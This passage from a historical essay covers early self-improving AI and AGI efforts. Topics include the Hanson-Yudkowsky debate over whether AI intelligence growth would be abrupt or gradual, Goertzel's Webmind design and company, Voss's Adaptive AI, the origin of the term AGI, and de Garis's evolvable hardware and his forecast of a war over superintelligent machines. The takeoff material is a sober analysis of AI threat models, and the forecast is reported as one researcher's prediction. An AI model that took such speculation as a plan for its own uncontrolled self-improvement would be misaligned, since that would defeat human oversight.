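The total improvement is the sum of the gains. The AI would raise I until it got stuck, then do the same with O, and keep alternating. A small total meant the AI had bottlenecked, and a large one meant it had broken through. Yudkowsky claimed that for any reasonable function, the resulting curve is "either flat or sharp".

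This is mathematically false. Hanson pointed out that growth depends on the shape of C. If C is concave, so that each addition to intelligence raises the rate of improvement by less than the one before, growth is slower than exponential. If C is convex, growth is faster than exponential, though it may stay very slow for a long time. For example, if the rate of improvement is proportional to the square root of intelligence, intelligence neither stalls nor explodes but grows roughly with the square of time.

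Yudkowsky had suggested that once intelligence depends on technology, a realistic equation for technology t would be t′ = e^t, under which technology reaches infinity in a finite time. Hanson replied that the equation needs constants, and that with some values substantial growth could take centuries. For example, if technology starts at zero and grows at 0.01 × e^(0.5t) a year, it reaches infinity after 200 years.

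Hanson asked why anyone should expect a strongly convex C. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI can't apply the same optimization trick repeatedly. If a trick yields a small gain, the next gain is likely to be zero. A big gain, however, frees enough computing power for the AI to redesign itself in a major way, which is likely to lead to another big gain. He added that steady progress on a human timescale would be a remarkable coincidence, given how differently computers and brains work. When Hanson pressed the question, Yudkowsky reposted the same paragraphs.

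The point about coincidence is somewhat persuasive, because nothing ties a program's pace to a person's. But it applies only to an AI working alone on its own code. If the AI has to wait for experiments, new chips or people, their pace limits its own, as More had said at the start.

Hanson next offered a small model of his own. The AI has a list of ideas for optimizing itself, and each idea either fails or makes it 10 percent better. As it improves, it can try out ideas more quickly. But it will start with the easiest and most promising ones, so over time it goes through more failures to find each success, and each success takes more work. Whether progress speeds up or slows down can depend on a small difference in how fast that work grows, as some invented numbers show. If every success makes the AI 10 percent faster but the next one takes 20 percent more work, each success takes about 9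 percent longer than the last, and progress slows down. If the next one takes only 5 percent more work, the successes come faster and faster, and an unlimited number of them would together take no more than 22 times as long as the first.

Hanson asked why an AI's abilities should improve faster than its problems get harder, when this had not happened in computer hardware. He had made a similar objection to an example on Yudkowsky's website, in which computers as capable as human researchers double their own speed in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so reach infinite speed after four years. Hanson argued that the number of people designing computer hardware had grown for half a century, but the doubling time had not shrunk in proportion. He had no figures and asked if anyone else did. Yudkowsky said the example was only an illustration.

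The list of ideas impressed Yudkowsky more. "Now that's the kind of argument I wanted to hear!" he wrote. He agreed that an AI at a fixed level of intelligence would have a spurt of ideas and then level off, as AM and Eurisko had. He thought the outcome depended on whether the spurt would carry the AI to a new level. He compared the AI to someone climbing a ladder on which each rung lengthens the climber's arms. A climber who can reach the next rung may go all the way up, but one who still can't after a few tries will hang there until a human gives them a boost.

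This was also his answer to the argument that growth is social. He argued that a society advances at a fairly constant pace because it has many ordinary minds and an occasional genius, who gets it past each obstacle but has only a limited number of new ideas, whereas an AI has a single level of intelligence. He asked Hanson to imagine that all the world's physicists had the same brainpower. They would not discover Newton's theory of gravitation until they were all Newtons, and they would then stay Newtons until they all became Einsteins.

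Hanson replied that programmers who redesign an AI's architecture also have a list of ideas and try the best ones first. Yudkowsky said he meant the levels that the AI pushes itself through. He argued that each time the AI's intelligence jumps, it can come up with a new list, and that if it can't, the jump was too small. On 28 September Hanson answered that many familiar kinds of growth renew their lists in the same way, and that this has rarely led to growth faster than exponential.

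AM and Eurisko were good evidence that a self-improving program can get stuck at one level, but Yudkowsky had no example of one that had reached the next. Hanson had told him on 25 September that he had yet to see a coherent argument for the claim, though he was not calling it false. After another round of the debate in 2008, Yudkowsky proposed in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that each side write down its curves for the return on investment in intelligence and say which ones historical evidence had already ruled out.

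## The design of Webmind, 1997 to 2000

Ben Goertzel was trying to build a self-improving AI while Hanson and Yudkowsky were arguing about a hypothetical one. Goertzel, who had taught mathematics, psychology and computer science, began coding Webmind in April 1997. He intended it to be a general AI running on a network of ordinary computers, and he expected it to rewrite its own code eventually. He planned to build a program based on a theory of what a mind is, teach it, and only then let it improve itself.

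### Mind as a network of patterns

Goertzel had developed this theory in four academic books and called it the psynet model, from "psy" for mind and "net" for network. In *Webmind*, Goertzel (2001) described a mind as a system of small processes, or "actors", that can transform, create and destroy one another. Many of them recognize patterns in the world or in other actors. A thought or a feeling is a group of actors that keep re-creating each other and help the system reach its goals. Actors also pass attention to related actors, an idea Goertzel took from the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce.

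The relationships connect the same actors in two networks, which Goertzel together called the "dual network". The associative network connects things that are similar or tend to occur together. The hierarchical network connects specific things to general ones. He compared this to a library catalog that lists related topics, broader headings and narrower headings for every topic. The two networks have to fit each other, so that things grouped under one heading are also similar. A heading for birds is useful because sparrows and robins are alike in many ways, but a heading for things that begin with S would group entries with little else in common.

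A system whose actors keep creating new actors will soon fill any memory, so forgetting is part of the theory. After seeing many birds in flight, a mind can keep the pattern "birds fly" and discard most of the sightings. Goertzel thought minds need to reason because they forget. A mind that remembered everything might recall seeing a bird fall, but one that has forgotten such cases, or never saw any, can still infer that birds can fall by combining "birds fly" with "flying objects can fall". Because the system constantly creates actors and deletes the less useful ones, its contents evolve by natural selection.

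Short-term memory has to be small for a related reason. It examines every possible grouping of its items, and N items can form 2^N groups. Seven items give 128 groups, but 30 give more than a billion.

The theory describes the structure a mind should end up with, but not which actors would produce it. In *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, a personal account of the project, Goertzel (2001) wrote that he had tried for years to turn the model into a rigorous mathematical theory and had failed. He said he had instead a framework that showed him how not to build a thinking machine and gave him the right general direction.

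### What to build and what to leave to learning

Goertzel's first attempt to build one, in 1994, did little except use up the computer's memory. *WebMind*, his undated white paper from before 1999, explains what was wrong with the purest version of the idea, which he also tried in 1994. In that version, a programmer fills a computer with a "primordial soup" of simple transformations, feeds it data, rewards success, and waits for a mind to evolve. Goertzel concluded that a single process would have to accomplish the evolution of a species, the growth of a body, and the learning of an individual. People are born with much of the structure of a mind in the brain, so he decided to build in more of that structure.

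Webmind would start with routines for the first steps in processing text and numbers, and with a fixed set of actor types. Anything else the programmers added was to be a shortcut to something the system could have learned on its own in a reasonable time. Goertzel called the choice of what to build in the hardest question of the early design. Actors that were too specialized would make the system inflexible, while actors that were too general would make its data hard for the system to handle.

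The choice of hardware was also a compromise. *Webmind's Digital Environment*, an unpublished manuscript by Ben Goertzel and his father Ted, a sociologist, describes how Ben first tried supercomputers. One had processors that all had to do the same thing at the same time, which suited mathematics better than minds. Another had processors that could work independently, but it was very awkward to program. By the mid-1990s, networks of PCs were overtaking both, so he settled on PCs and on Java, then a new programming language. The same Java program can run on any machine that has the right supporting software, and Java makes it fairly easy for machines to exchange messages. However, in the company's own tests, programs in the older language C++ ran about 2.5 times as fast.

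### Nodes, links and wanderers

Most actors in the software were nodes. Each node was a Java object, a bundle of data and the procedures that act on it. Some nodes stood for a document or a series of numbers, and others for a word, a category or a user's question. Goertzel and Goertzel mentioned several dozen types of node. By 2001 there were about 100, and a dozen types of link. Links were also actors, and each recorded a relationship between nodes, such as similarity or membership in a category. A third kind of actor, the wanderers, moved from node to node and built new links.

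A wanderer builds a link by comparing the links that two nodes already have. For example, if "sparrow" and "robin" both have links to "wings", "nest" and "egg", the wanderer can link them as similar. These similarity links make up the associative network, and links from members to categories make up the hierarchical network.

Webmind allocated attention, in the form of processor time, according to each node's calculated importance. Each node had a level of activation and passed some of it along its links, much as in a neural network. In a hypothetical example, the node for "bank" has an activation of 10 and passes on half, and its links to "loan" and "river" have weights of 0.8 and 0.2. "Loan" then receives 4 and "river" receives 1. The system calculated a node's importance from its activation and from how useful recent work on it had been. It could delete nodes and links that stayed unimportant.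 A computer of the time had between one and four processors for millions of nodes, so this calculation largely determined which nodes Webmind worked on.

The rules for reasoning came mostly from Pei Wang, the company's first paid employee, who had designed a logic for systems that never have enough knowledge or time. The reasoning process picked important nodes it had not worked on recently and derived new links from their existing ones. Goertzel wanted it to transfer meanings from familiar subjects to unfamiliar ones. For example, Webmind could learn from financial data what a "big" change is, then apply that to a sentence about a big upheaval in the Japanese government, of which it had no direct experience.

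Webmind formed new ideas by splitting and merging nodes and by simulated evolution. A programmer who wanted a type of node to evolve had to give it three procedures: one to change a node at random, one to cross it with another node, and one to measure how well it performed. The system could then breed better versions over many generations.

### A news story and a share index

As an example, the white paper describes how Webmind uses these parts to predict the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of American share prices. Webmind stores the history of the index in a DataNode and each day's market report in a TextNode. It sorts the words of the report into grammatical and semantic categories, parses the sentences, and turns them into further nodes and links. A TimeSet holds the reports in date order.

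An agent attached to the index and the reports then searches Webmind's concepts for one whose presence in the news on a given day helps to trade the index. Suppose it finds a concept representing trouble at Asian banks. It scores each report by how relevant the concept is to it, and the scores might be 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 over three days. The scores go into a new DataNode called a text indicator, which is a series of numbers and so the same kind of object as the index or its moving average.

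A TradingRuleNode can therefore combine the two, for example in a rule to sell when the bank-trouble score is above 0.5 and the index is below its ten-day average. Simulated evolution varies such rules and keeps the ones that would have made the most money.

The company tested this on five markets. Goertzel reported that the system predicted the market's direction correctly 53.5 to 63.5 percent of the time without the text indicators. With them, its accuracy ranged from 68.2 percent for US Treasury bond futures to 90 percent for the Dow, and the simulated yearly profit on the Dow rose from 63.8 to 172.3 percent. These numbers are hard to believe. A search through enough concepts will always find some that match past prices by chance, so the test is only meaningful if the search never used the days on which the rules were tested. The white paper's report of the results doesn't mention any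 such precaution.

The test also involved less of Webmind than the trace suggests, because the engine handled only the text and a separate program did the numerical analysis. The company later found that a simpler program could make the same predictions without the full engine. Webmind's best-tested application was therefore weak evidence for the theory that general intelligence would emerge from all the parts together.

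### Teaching a baby

The programmers had the most trouble with language. At first they hoped that Webmind would learn it by finding patterns in texts, but Goertzel admitted that this "didn't work very well". They then added databases of grammatical rules written by linguists. These helped with some tasks, but Goertzel considered them acceptable only if the system could revise them from its own experience. It had little experience because it could do little besides read.

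Between 1999 and 2000, the programmers added "schemas" to Webmind's design. These were small programs for perceiving, acting and thinking, built out of nodes so that Webmind could reason about them and evolve new ones. To learn a schema, the system would choose an important goal it was failing to reach, look for schemas that had served similar goals in similar situations, and cross and alter them, using reasoning to estimate how well each would work.

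They also designed an interface called Baby Webmind, which let a person chat with the system and press buttons to reward or punish it. Its world was a collection of computer files, on which it could perform several dozen operations. One node held its level of happiness, which was to rise when the people using the interface were happy, when the system discovered something interesting, or when someone pressed the reward button. Webmind would learn which actions raised its happiness, and Goertzel planned to change the definition of happiness by hand as the system matured.

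In this world Webmind was meant to learn what words mean. If someone told it about moving to a new house, it would relate this to moving a file from one directory to another. Goertzel expected it to understand human life only by analogy with its own experience. He called this a conjecture, because in April 2001 that part of the system did not work yet.

### How Webmind was to rewrite itself

Version 1.0 would improve itself only modestly, by monitoring its own performance and adjusting its numerical settings. Version 2.0 was meant to rewrite its source code. In Goertzel's terms, Webmind was itself one very large schema, so improving it was a case of schema learning, the same process that would find a better way to sort files.

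He laid out four steps. First, people create a fairly intelligent AI that they can teach and talk to. They then teach it programming languages, algorithms and data structures. Next, it practices by writing and improving simple programs. Once it has enough experience as a software engineer and knows enough about AI, it begins to improve itself.

For the last step, Webmind would need a useful view of its own code. A friendly company, Supercompilers LLC, was building a tool that analyzes a Java program and maps it into a graph of the states the program can pass through. Webmind could represent such a graph with nodes and links, then reason about it, mutate it or cross it with others. It would also need to know why programmers write code one way rather than another. Goertzel doubted that it could learn this from research papers, which are less precise than they look. He preferred to have people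 write the knowledge in Mizar, a formal language for mathematics, and translate it into nodes. He wrote that he would have started on this at once if he had unlimited staff.

Yudkowsky's seed AI was to start rewriting itself much earlier, in order to become intelligent. Goertzel wasn't certain that this was wrong, but after a lot of thought he had not seen a good way to do it. He pointed out that a small self-modifying program is easy to write but isn't intelligent, and that an intelligent program is so large and intricate that it is hard to improve.

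Webmind would understand programming before it changed its own code, which avoided one of Eurisko's problems. Another remained, because Lenat's mutations had worked only on short pieces of code and Webmind was very large. Learning even ordinary schemas took more computing power than any other part of the system. Goertzel hoped to spread that work over thousands or millions of PCs on the internet, and acknowledged that the difficulty of learning schemas indicated how hard self-modification would be.

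Goertzel was confident that the gains from self-improvement would compound, so that Webmind's intelligence would grow exponentially and pass the human level in years rather than hours. He did not answer Hanson's 1998 objection that the remaining improvements also get harder.

### What ran by April 2001

The company closed at the start of April 2001, and Goertzel's accounts from that month describe how far each part had got.

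| Part of the design | State in April 2001 |
|---|---|
| Reading news to predict markets | Working, in a simpler program that used pieces of the engine |
| Finding relationships between words and concepts | Working; the engine could export them as rules for simpler search and classification software |
| All modules together on many machines | Running as version 0.5 since early 2001, but far too slow to teach |
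| The "cognitive core", the processes Goertzel considered essential to thought | Mostly coded, but not all tried in realistic situations or in interesting combinations |
| Learning the meaning of words from experience | Designed, not yet working |
| Learning new schemas | Some experiments; needed far more computing power |
| Rewriting its own source code | Planned for version 2.0 |

The first Java version of Webmind showed that an intelligent system would need billions of agents rather than a small collection. As the programmers added more specialized agents, the code could not support them, and in late 1999 a team in Brazil began rewriting the core from scratch. The result, version 0.5, had millions of nodes and billions of links. Goertzel estimated that it was "hundreds of times too slow to even seriously teach it", and it used too much memory.

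One cause was that the programmers had designed the system to let them try out almost any process, and this flexibility made each process slower and increased its memory use. After the closure, one of the Brazilian engineers rewrote the most critical parts of the cognitive core in about 5,000 lines of C, a faster language. The whole Java system had more than 750,000 lines, but this comparison somewhat overstates the reduction, because most of the Java code handled necessary tasks such as communication between machines, and Goertzel meant to keep it. He expected the redesign to make Webmind faster by several orders of magnitude.

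The interaction between components was another problem. Hundreds of numerical settings controlled things such as how speculative the reasoning was and how far associations spread, and changing one could alter the effect of others. The programmers had to find good values by experiment, but the system was so slow that each experiment took too long. When Webmind behaved badly, they could not easily tell whether the cause was a poor setting or a bug, so they ended up tuning and debugging at the same time.

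Goertzel proposed to tune each module's settings separately and use the results as a starting point for the whole system. He said the settings that worked best for a module by itself had generally been at least acceptable in combination. This is in tension with his main criticism of other AI researchers, which was that they studied one aspect of the mind at a time. He argued that the best way to build a part in isolation is often very different from the best way to build it into a complete mind. If so, the best settings may well differ too.

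Goertzel was still optimistic, writing that with new funding the team could finish version 1.0 in 9 to 24 months and give it the ability to rewrite its own code within another couple of years. *The Webmind AI Engine* (Goertzel, 2001), another version of the article, gave 18 to 24 months for version 1.0. Both estimates assumed that the system would learn well once it was fast enough, though nobody had yet been able to teach it.

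### Emergence and planned parts

Goertzel's white paper held that intelligence depends on having mechanisms from which the right structures emerge, not on any particular mechanism. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) took the opposite approach. He divided general intelligence into many specialized, interdependent processes and arranged them in five levels, each with a function he tried to specify in advance.

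The difference matters most when something goes wrong. If an AI reads about sparrows and robins for a week without forming a concept of birds, and its design has a component for forming concepts, its builders know where to look first. In Webmind, the concept was supposed to result from wanderers, activation, reasoning and forgetting all acting on the same nodes, so the fault could lie in any of these or in the balance between them. Goertzel wrote that such a system is hard to program and debug because each part gets its meaning largely from its interaction with the others, but he thought no other approach could succeed.

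In practice, Goertzel relied on emergence less each year. The team first concentrated on the framework in which agents would interact. From 1999 it concentrated on the agents themselves, with separate modules for reasoning, language, evolution and motivation, which Goertzel compared to the specialized regions of the brain. By 2001 the Webmind design included components for most of the functions in a psychology textbook. He still expected coordination among these components to emerge and form a single mind with a sense of itself, but version 0.5 ran too slowly to show whether it would.

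## Intelligenesis and the AI start-ups that followed it, 1997 to 2002

Goertzel funded Webmind by starting a company that was to support itself by selling simpler products until the thinking machine was ready. He and Lisa Pazer, a former Wall Street analyst, founded Intelligenesis Corporation in New York in 1997. They had met online in late 1996, when he held a research post in Perth, Australia, and she had left her job to look after her children and write fiction. She found some of his stories on the web, and then an article about the intelligence he expected to emerge from the internet.

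Intelligenesis had four other founders. Ken Silverman, a friend from college, took over most of the programming in September 1997. Onar Aam was a philosopher and composer in Norway, and Paul Baclace was a software engineer in California. Jeff Pressing, a psychology professor in Melbourne, had worked on predicting markets. Pazer was the only businessperson among the six and became the first chief executive.

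The first product was also her idea. On Wall Street, the analysts who studied charts had sat in a different room from those who, like her, followed the news. She asked Goertzel whether his software could do both jobs at once, and he said this would be easy compared with human-level conversation.

The trade journalist John Rogers reported that, according to Intelligenesis, adding information from texts had raised the profits of five trading models by 300 to over 1,100 percent. The gain on the Dow was only about 170 percent by the figures in Goertzel's white paper. The two accounts may describe different versions of the test, but the gap was another reason for a customer to be careful.

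### From six founders to 130 staff

The founders had almost no money until early 1998, when Pazer's family invested enough to last a few months. Goertzel later described the next year as a series of narrow escapes. A column in the Wall Street Journal brought in money from wealthy readers that lasted about half a year. A friend then lent a substantial sum, and a small venture capital firm in Chicago invested in early 1999. More than once, money reached the bank a couple of hours before the paychecks went out.

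Goertzel thought only a few of these investors understood the project. One partner in the Chicago firm sold it as a good story for cocktail parties, since the investors would either get rich or be able to say they had been in on "a really interesting swindle". The internet boom made this a workable way to raise money. By early 1999 the founders expected revenue soon, so they were trying to persuade venture capitalists to invest less than the venture capitalists wanted to.

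On 22 April 1999, Intelligenesis (1999) announced that Andy Siciliano, who had run foreign exchange at the Swiss bank UBS, was its new chief executive. He invested his own money and later brought in friends and associates. The company had more than 50 employees by then and planned to release Webmind 1.0 by the end of the year. It later renamed itself Webmind Inc.

The company's largest office was in Belo Horizonte, Brazil. It began in the summer of 1998 with Cassio Pennachin, a 21-year-old student who answered a job advertisement and offered to work free for a month. When American programmers emailed him their code, he politely asked to make a few changes, then returned a new version that kept about three of the original lines. Goertzel let him hire assistants until 60 of the company's 130 employees worked there. At most 45 to 50 people across the company worked on the AI itself.

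Goertzel's history gives no total cost, but the prices he quoted later in 2001 allow a rough estimate. He said $100,000 would pay six Brazilian engineers for six months, and that American labor cost about three times as much. At those rates, 60 people in Brazil and 70 elsewhere would have cost about $9 million a year. The company was that large for only part of its life, so wages over three years probably came to $10 million to $20 million.

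### What the company sold

The Market Predictor was very hard to sell. Goertzel had expected people to beg for the chance to trade with it, but they listened with interest and paid nothing, even when Siciliano was present. Goertzel blamed the number of frauds and self-deceived experts in the business. Yet the customers' doubts were reasonable, because as late as June 2001 the system had only 11 months of real-time results, all from paper trading, in which no money is at stake.

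In 1999 the company moved into tools for managing information on the internet. Goertzel recalled that investors valued financial funds at about twice their earnings and internet companies at "infinity times earnings". The company's first attempt used the Market Predictor to pick out the best posts on financial message boards. It worked badly because a hundred posts insulting Microsoft may help forecast the share price but are not worth reading.

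The programmers then built a general tool for sorting documents, the Webmind Classification System. One customer used it to count positive and negative messages about a company. Goertzel claimed it was 98 percent accurate, compared with 40 to 60 percent for rival products, but he didn't say on what test. The company also developed a search engine and a program that recommended products to online shoppers. Like the Market Predictor, these products ran without the full AI engine.

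Sales were small. The engineers often spent weeks or months helping a customer use the software before the company realized it should charge for this work. Then technology shares collapsed, and many interested firms stopped buying.

### The closure

In the summer of 2000, an overseas media company agreed to invest, but it withdrew after eight months of negotiation. According to Webmind, arrangements to transfer the money had already begun. According to Goertzel's history, he and Siciliano later put together another round of funding, but a major part of it fell through because of a minor scandal involving one of the investors. By then the company had large debts, which deterred new investors.

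The company was still recruiting that winter, when it advertised for a German computational linguist to start immediately, with a choice of New York, Boston, Frankfurt or Belo Horizonte (Webmind, *fyi -- German, NY*, 2001). About ten weeks later it had no employees. The managers had spent the last month choosing which of their friends to lay off next. The Brazilian staff knew little about the trouble until they learned by email from New York that it was their last day.

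Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. Management expected to file for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a company sells its assets and ceases to exist. By June the plan was a prearranged Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which Siciliano and a large firm would bid for the software and designs.

### Whether the engine was nearly finished

Goertzel said in April that the company had failed because its money ran out when the engine was three-quarters complete. He compared his team to 45 engineers who have built all of the world's first rocket except the nosecone, and whose backers suggest making refrigerators instead. He wrote that the company would still exist if one key investor had stayed.

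He was probably right about why the company closed. It had never earned enough to pay its staff, so it could not survive without new investment, and many technology firms failed for the same reason in early 2001. Companies with poor designs don't always close, either. Goertzel pointed out that Lenat's Cyc project had kept its funding since 1984 without producing a thinking machine.

The claim that the engine was three-quarters complete is much weaker. The blogger apenwarr (2008), in *A serious case of JustOneMoreBug*, noted that Goertzel's own history undermines it, because development was originally supposed to take a few months. The team had felt "almost there" in 1999, before it had to rewrite the core, and again at the end of 2000, before it found the new version too slow to teach. In April 1999 the first full release was due in eight months. Two years later, the company gave mid-2002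 as the engine's completion date, more than a year away.

The fraction was also a poor measure of progress, because three-quarters of the planned code might not produce three-quarters of the planned intelligence. Nobody had yet seen the core processes work together on a realistic task.

In April, Goertzel thought most of Webmind's Java code was still useful, but by June he had more use for the designs than for most of the code. In *Cognitive Bioscience*, a June message to potential investors, Goertzel (2001) wrote that Webmind "never had a credible business model". He called the Java framework a bad mistake because Java had not become faster as quickly as the team expected. Three people had rebuilt about a third of the core in two months, mainly in C.

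The speed of that work supports his view that much of the trouble was in the engineering, but it doesn't show that the design would have produced a mind. More money in 2001 would have paid for a test of the design. It is far less certain that the money would have paid for the last quarter of the work needed to build a thinking machine.

### The successors to Webmind

The New Zealand office set out to rebuild the Classification System and sell it. One programmer went home to Bulgaria to write his own thinking machine, which he said would take three months. Goertzel, Pennachin and a few dozen others, most of them in Brazil, kept working on the AI engine without pay.

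They first founded a nonprofit, the Real AI Institute, which admitted that the team had become "bogged down" in the technical problems of large software projects and was starting over. It asked for $500,000 by the end of August 2001 to support Goertzel, Pei Wang and 12 people in Belo Horizonte for a year. In return, it expected to put a "baby digital mind" on its website by the end of March 2002.

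Goertzel thought investors would be easier to find than donors, so he also proposed a company called Cognitive Bioscience. It would sell software for analyzing which genes are active in a cell and which proteins it makes, using a version of the AI engine named Biomind. He wanted $100,000 for a prototype and then $1 million. He predicted that the company would make a profit within about a year of getting the $1 million and have revenues of $20 million to $80 million in 2003. The profits would pay for work on general AI.

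He also had a scientific reason for choosing biology. A young AI needs a rich supply of data, and he had come to think that it could not learn much about the everyday physical world without a robot's sensors. Molecular biology offers large amounts of varied data, and common sense helps little in understanding most of it, so a machine without common sense is at less of a disadvantage. Yudkowsky wanted his AI to perceive program code from the start, but Goertzel considered code a very poor first subject because it consists largely of processes rather than data.

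Two companies grew out of this work, Biomind LLC and Novamente LLC. Goertzel was chief executive of both, and Pennachin was chief technology officer. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, Biomind licensed its biological analysis software to the US National Institutes of Health and the Centers for Disease Control, while Novamente worked on software that answers questions in ordinary language.

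The Real AI Institute had promised general AI by March 2002 but missed that deadline. The publisher's page for Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence*, which came out several years later, lists the Novamente AI Engine among projects still in development. This is some evidence that Webmind had not been nearly finished, but it is not conclusive, because Webmind's successors had far fewer people.

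### Peter Voss and Adaptive AI

Peter Voss, an entrepreneur with a background in electronics and business software, estimated that very few people were seriously working on general AI, and Goertzel quoted his estimate with approval in April 2001. According to Voss, 80 percent of AI researchers didn't want to work on general intelligence. Journals and funding bodies pushed 80 percent of the others into different work, and 80 percent of those who remained started from wrong ideas. That left eight researchers in a thousand, and Voss thought nearly all of them lacked the resources they needed.

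According to *About Peter Voss*, Voss founded his own company, Adaptive A.I. Inc., in December 2001. *Essentials of general intelligence* (Voss, 2002) described its design. Voss defined general intelligence as the ability to learn anything, at least in principle, and argued that it needs only a limited number of components if they are closely integrated. He thought a machine should be judged by how well it acquires knowledge and skills, not by how much it already knows or can do. He therefore rejected both large databases of facts, like Cyc, and hand-written skills.

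The system used "probes" to sense and act on its surroundings, a central network to store everything it learned, and a control program to coordinate the two. A probe turned what it sensed into a list of numbers, one for each feature. For example, a probe might report an object's color as 0.80 and its size as 0.30 when the network already held a pattern with the values 0.78 and 0.31. If the difference was within the tolerance for noise, the system merged the new observation into the old pattern, a step Voss called "nudging". An object with a color of 0.20 would get its own pattern. The system deleted patterns that turned out not to matter.

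Links connect patterns that occur together, follow one another or lie close in space. When the system recognizes one pattern, it partly activates the linked ones, which helps it interpret what comes next. Voss noted that the result somewhat resembled Goertzel's dual network. Actions are also patterns. The system learns them from a teacher or by random exploration, then ties them to situations and strengthens or weakens those ties according to the results. One probe senses the system's own settings, such as its learning rate, so the system can learn to adjust them in the same way.

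In one of Voss's planned tests, the system acts as a simulated security guard, watching a building through cameras. It learns the building's normal state, green, by looking. A trainer shows it examples of minor disturbances, which are yellow, and it must report everything else as red. It normally scans at low resolution to save effort, but it has to learn for itself to look more closely when something seems wrong, because only the details separate yellow from red. If the building changes, it must learn the new normal state without help from a programmer.

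This test involves no language. Voss wanted to reach roughly the level of an animal first, and called robotics, language and formal logic "a costly sideshow" at that stage. Webmind's programmers had struggled most with language, which was some reason to postpone it. Voss also gave a theoretical reason. People and higher animals differ little in their genes and diverged recently in evolutionary terms, so he inferred that abstract thought requires only modest additions to an animal's mind. In his model, it requires no new basic functions.

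The inference is doubtful because a small genetic change can have large effects, and the comparison doesn't show how hard it is to build the animal's mind. Voss also argued that a machine could manage with very limited senses and movement, because Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking showed that high intelligence doesn't depend on them. But both had human brains that evolution had shaped for seeing, hearing and moving, and an empty network of patterns lacks that inherited structure.

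Voss disagreed with Goertzel about simulated evolution. He accepted it for narrow problems, such as tuning a large set of variables, but thought it was wasteful for building a whole mind and produced results that were too hard to understand. Evolution also needs a score to select by, and nobody had a single measure of general intelligence. He preferred to design the parts explicitly, so that engineers could find and fix faults in them.

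Voss called his approach an example of seed AI. The system would start with a few well-chosen abilities and use them to gather knowledge. Once it was intelligent enough to understand its own design, it would deliberately improve that design. This order is closer to Goertzel's than to Yudkowsky's, because the system learns about the world before it does any rewriting.

Voss also believed that the hardware of 2002 was good enough for general intelligence. His prototype ran on one ordinary PC with a 2 GHz processor and 512 megabytes of memory, and could process several complex patterns a second against a store of more than a million features. That speed was usable in a simple two-dimensional world, but the program did not have general intelligence, so it could not show that a PC was enough. Voss wrote that the work "barely approaches higher-level animal cognition". His claim about hardware depended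 on his theory that the rest of intelligence would be an elaboration of the same few functions.

According to Lifeboat Foundation's *Peter Voss*, he led the company until 2017 and launched another, Smart Action, in 2008 to sell the technology.

### How "Real AI" became AGI

Voss wrote his description for a book that Goertzel and Pennachin were editing. In August 2002 its planned title was still "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel worried that "Real AI" was too controversial, presumably because it implied that other researchers' AI was not real. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, a New Zealander who had worked for him at Webmind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence".

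Voss said in an interview with Intel that he, Goertzel and Legg tried several ideas and settled on the phrase together. The two accounts are compatible if Legg proposed the words and the others agreed. Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, had already used the phrase in a 1997 article on the risks of future technology, but Goertzel learned of the article only some years after the book's title was chosen.

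Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer on the future of technology, was already using "strong AI" for much the same thing. Goertzel disliked that term because it implied that other programs were "weak", which seemed an unfair description of Deep Blue. Philosophers also used the term for a different idea, that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure. But Goertzel was not entirely happy with "general", since no real system can be equally good at everything.

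In the finished book, Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) used the name AGI for a body of work that they said had never had one. They distinguished it from ordinary AI research by its explicit aim of engineering general intelligence "in the short term". Wang (2007), in his online introduction *Artificial General Intelligence*, instead explains that many of the researchers take AGI to be what AI originally meant, and that they added the G because specialized work had taken over the older term. About 40 people attended a first workshop in 2006, and a regular conference followed in 2008.

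Of the people who had worked at Webmind, Legg took the idea furthest. He completed a doctorate on machine superintelligence in Switzerland, and with his supervisor, Marcus Hutter, he collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence. In 2009 he argued against relying entirely on one tightly controlled design. He proposed an organization that would fund several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. The next year he founded DeepMind in London with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought the company in 2014.

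## Brains evolved in hardware and the artilect war, 1993 to 2001

Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who had moved from theoretical physics to AI, thought brains were too complex to build except through simulated evolution, a method Voss considered too wasteful. In 1993 he joined ATR, a research laboratory in Kyoto, and began work on a machine that would evolve tens of thousands of small neural networks in hardware. People would then connect these into an artificial brain, which he said would have a billion neurons by 2001. The machine was not a seed AI, because it had no model of its own design and people chose every goal it evolved toward. But de Garis expected its successors to become vastly more intelligent than people, and he predicted that a war over whether to build them would kill billions.

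### From stick legs to programmable chips

De Garis started with genetic algorithms, a form of the simulated evolution that Webmind also used. A genetic algorithm represents possible solutions to a problem as strings of bits, called chromosomes, and gives each a score, called its fitness. It deletes the low-scoring strings and copies the others, flipping a few bits at random or swapping pieces between two strings, and repeats this for hundreds of generations.

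For his doctorate in Brussels, de Garis evolved a neural network that made a pair of simulated stick legs walk. In his book manuscript *The Artilect War*, de Garis (2001) recounts that the network had 16 neurons and 256 connections. Eight bits set the strength of each connection, so a chromosome had 2,048 bits. Its fitness was the distance the legs walked in a given time. He then evolved separate networks, or modules, that made a simulated four-legged creature walk, turn or react to its surroundings. Each added module slowed the simulation, and his computer could handle only about a dozen.

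In 1992 an engineer told de Garis about field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose users can set the functions of the logic blocks and the connections between them by loading a string of bits. Some FPGAs can be reloaded any number of times. De Garis realized that a genetic algorithm could treat the string as a chromosome and test real circuits at electronic speed. He called this evolvable hardware, and it grew into a research field with its own conferences.

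He also needed a medium in which networks could grow, and chose a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that are each in one of a fixed number of states. At every clock tick, each cell updates its state based on its current state and those of its neighbors. For example, a rule might turn an orange cell brown if the cell above it is red, the one to its right is yellow, the one below it is blue and the one to its left is green.

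His first three-dimensional network needed about 60,000 such rules, far too many to build into chips. In 1996 Felix Gers, a German student working with him, devised a much simpler version. Michael Korkin, an engineer in Colorado, then designed and built the hardware for it, which they named the CAM-Brain Machine (CAM stands for "cellular automata machine").

### Growing and breeding a module

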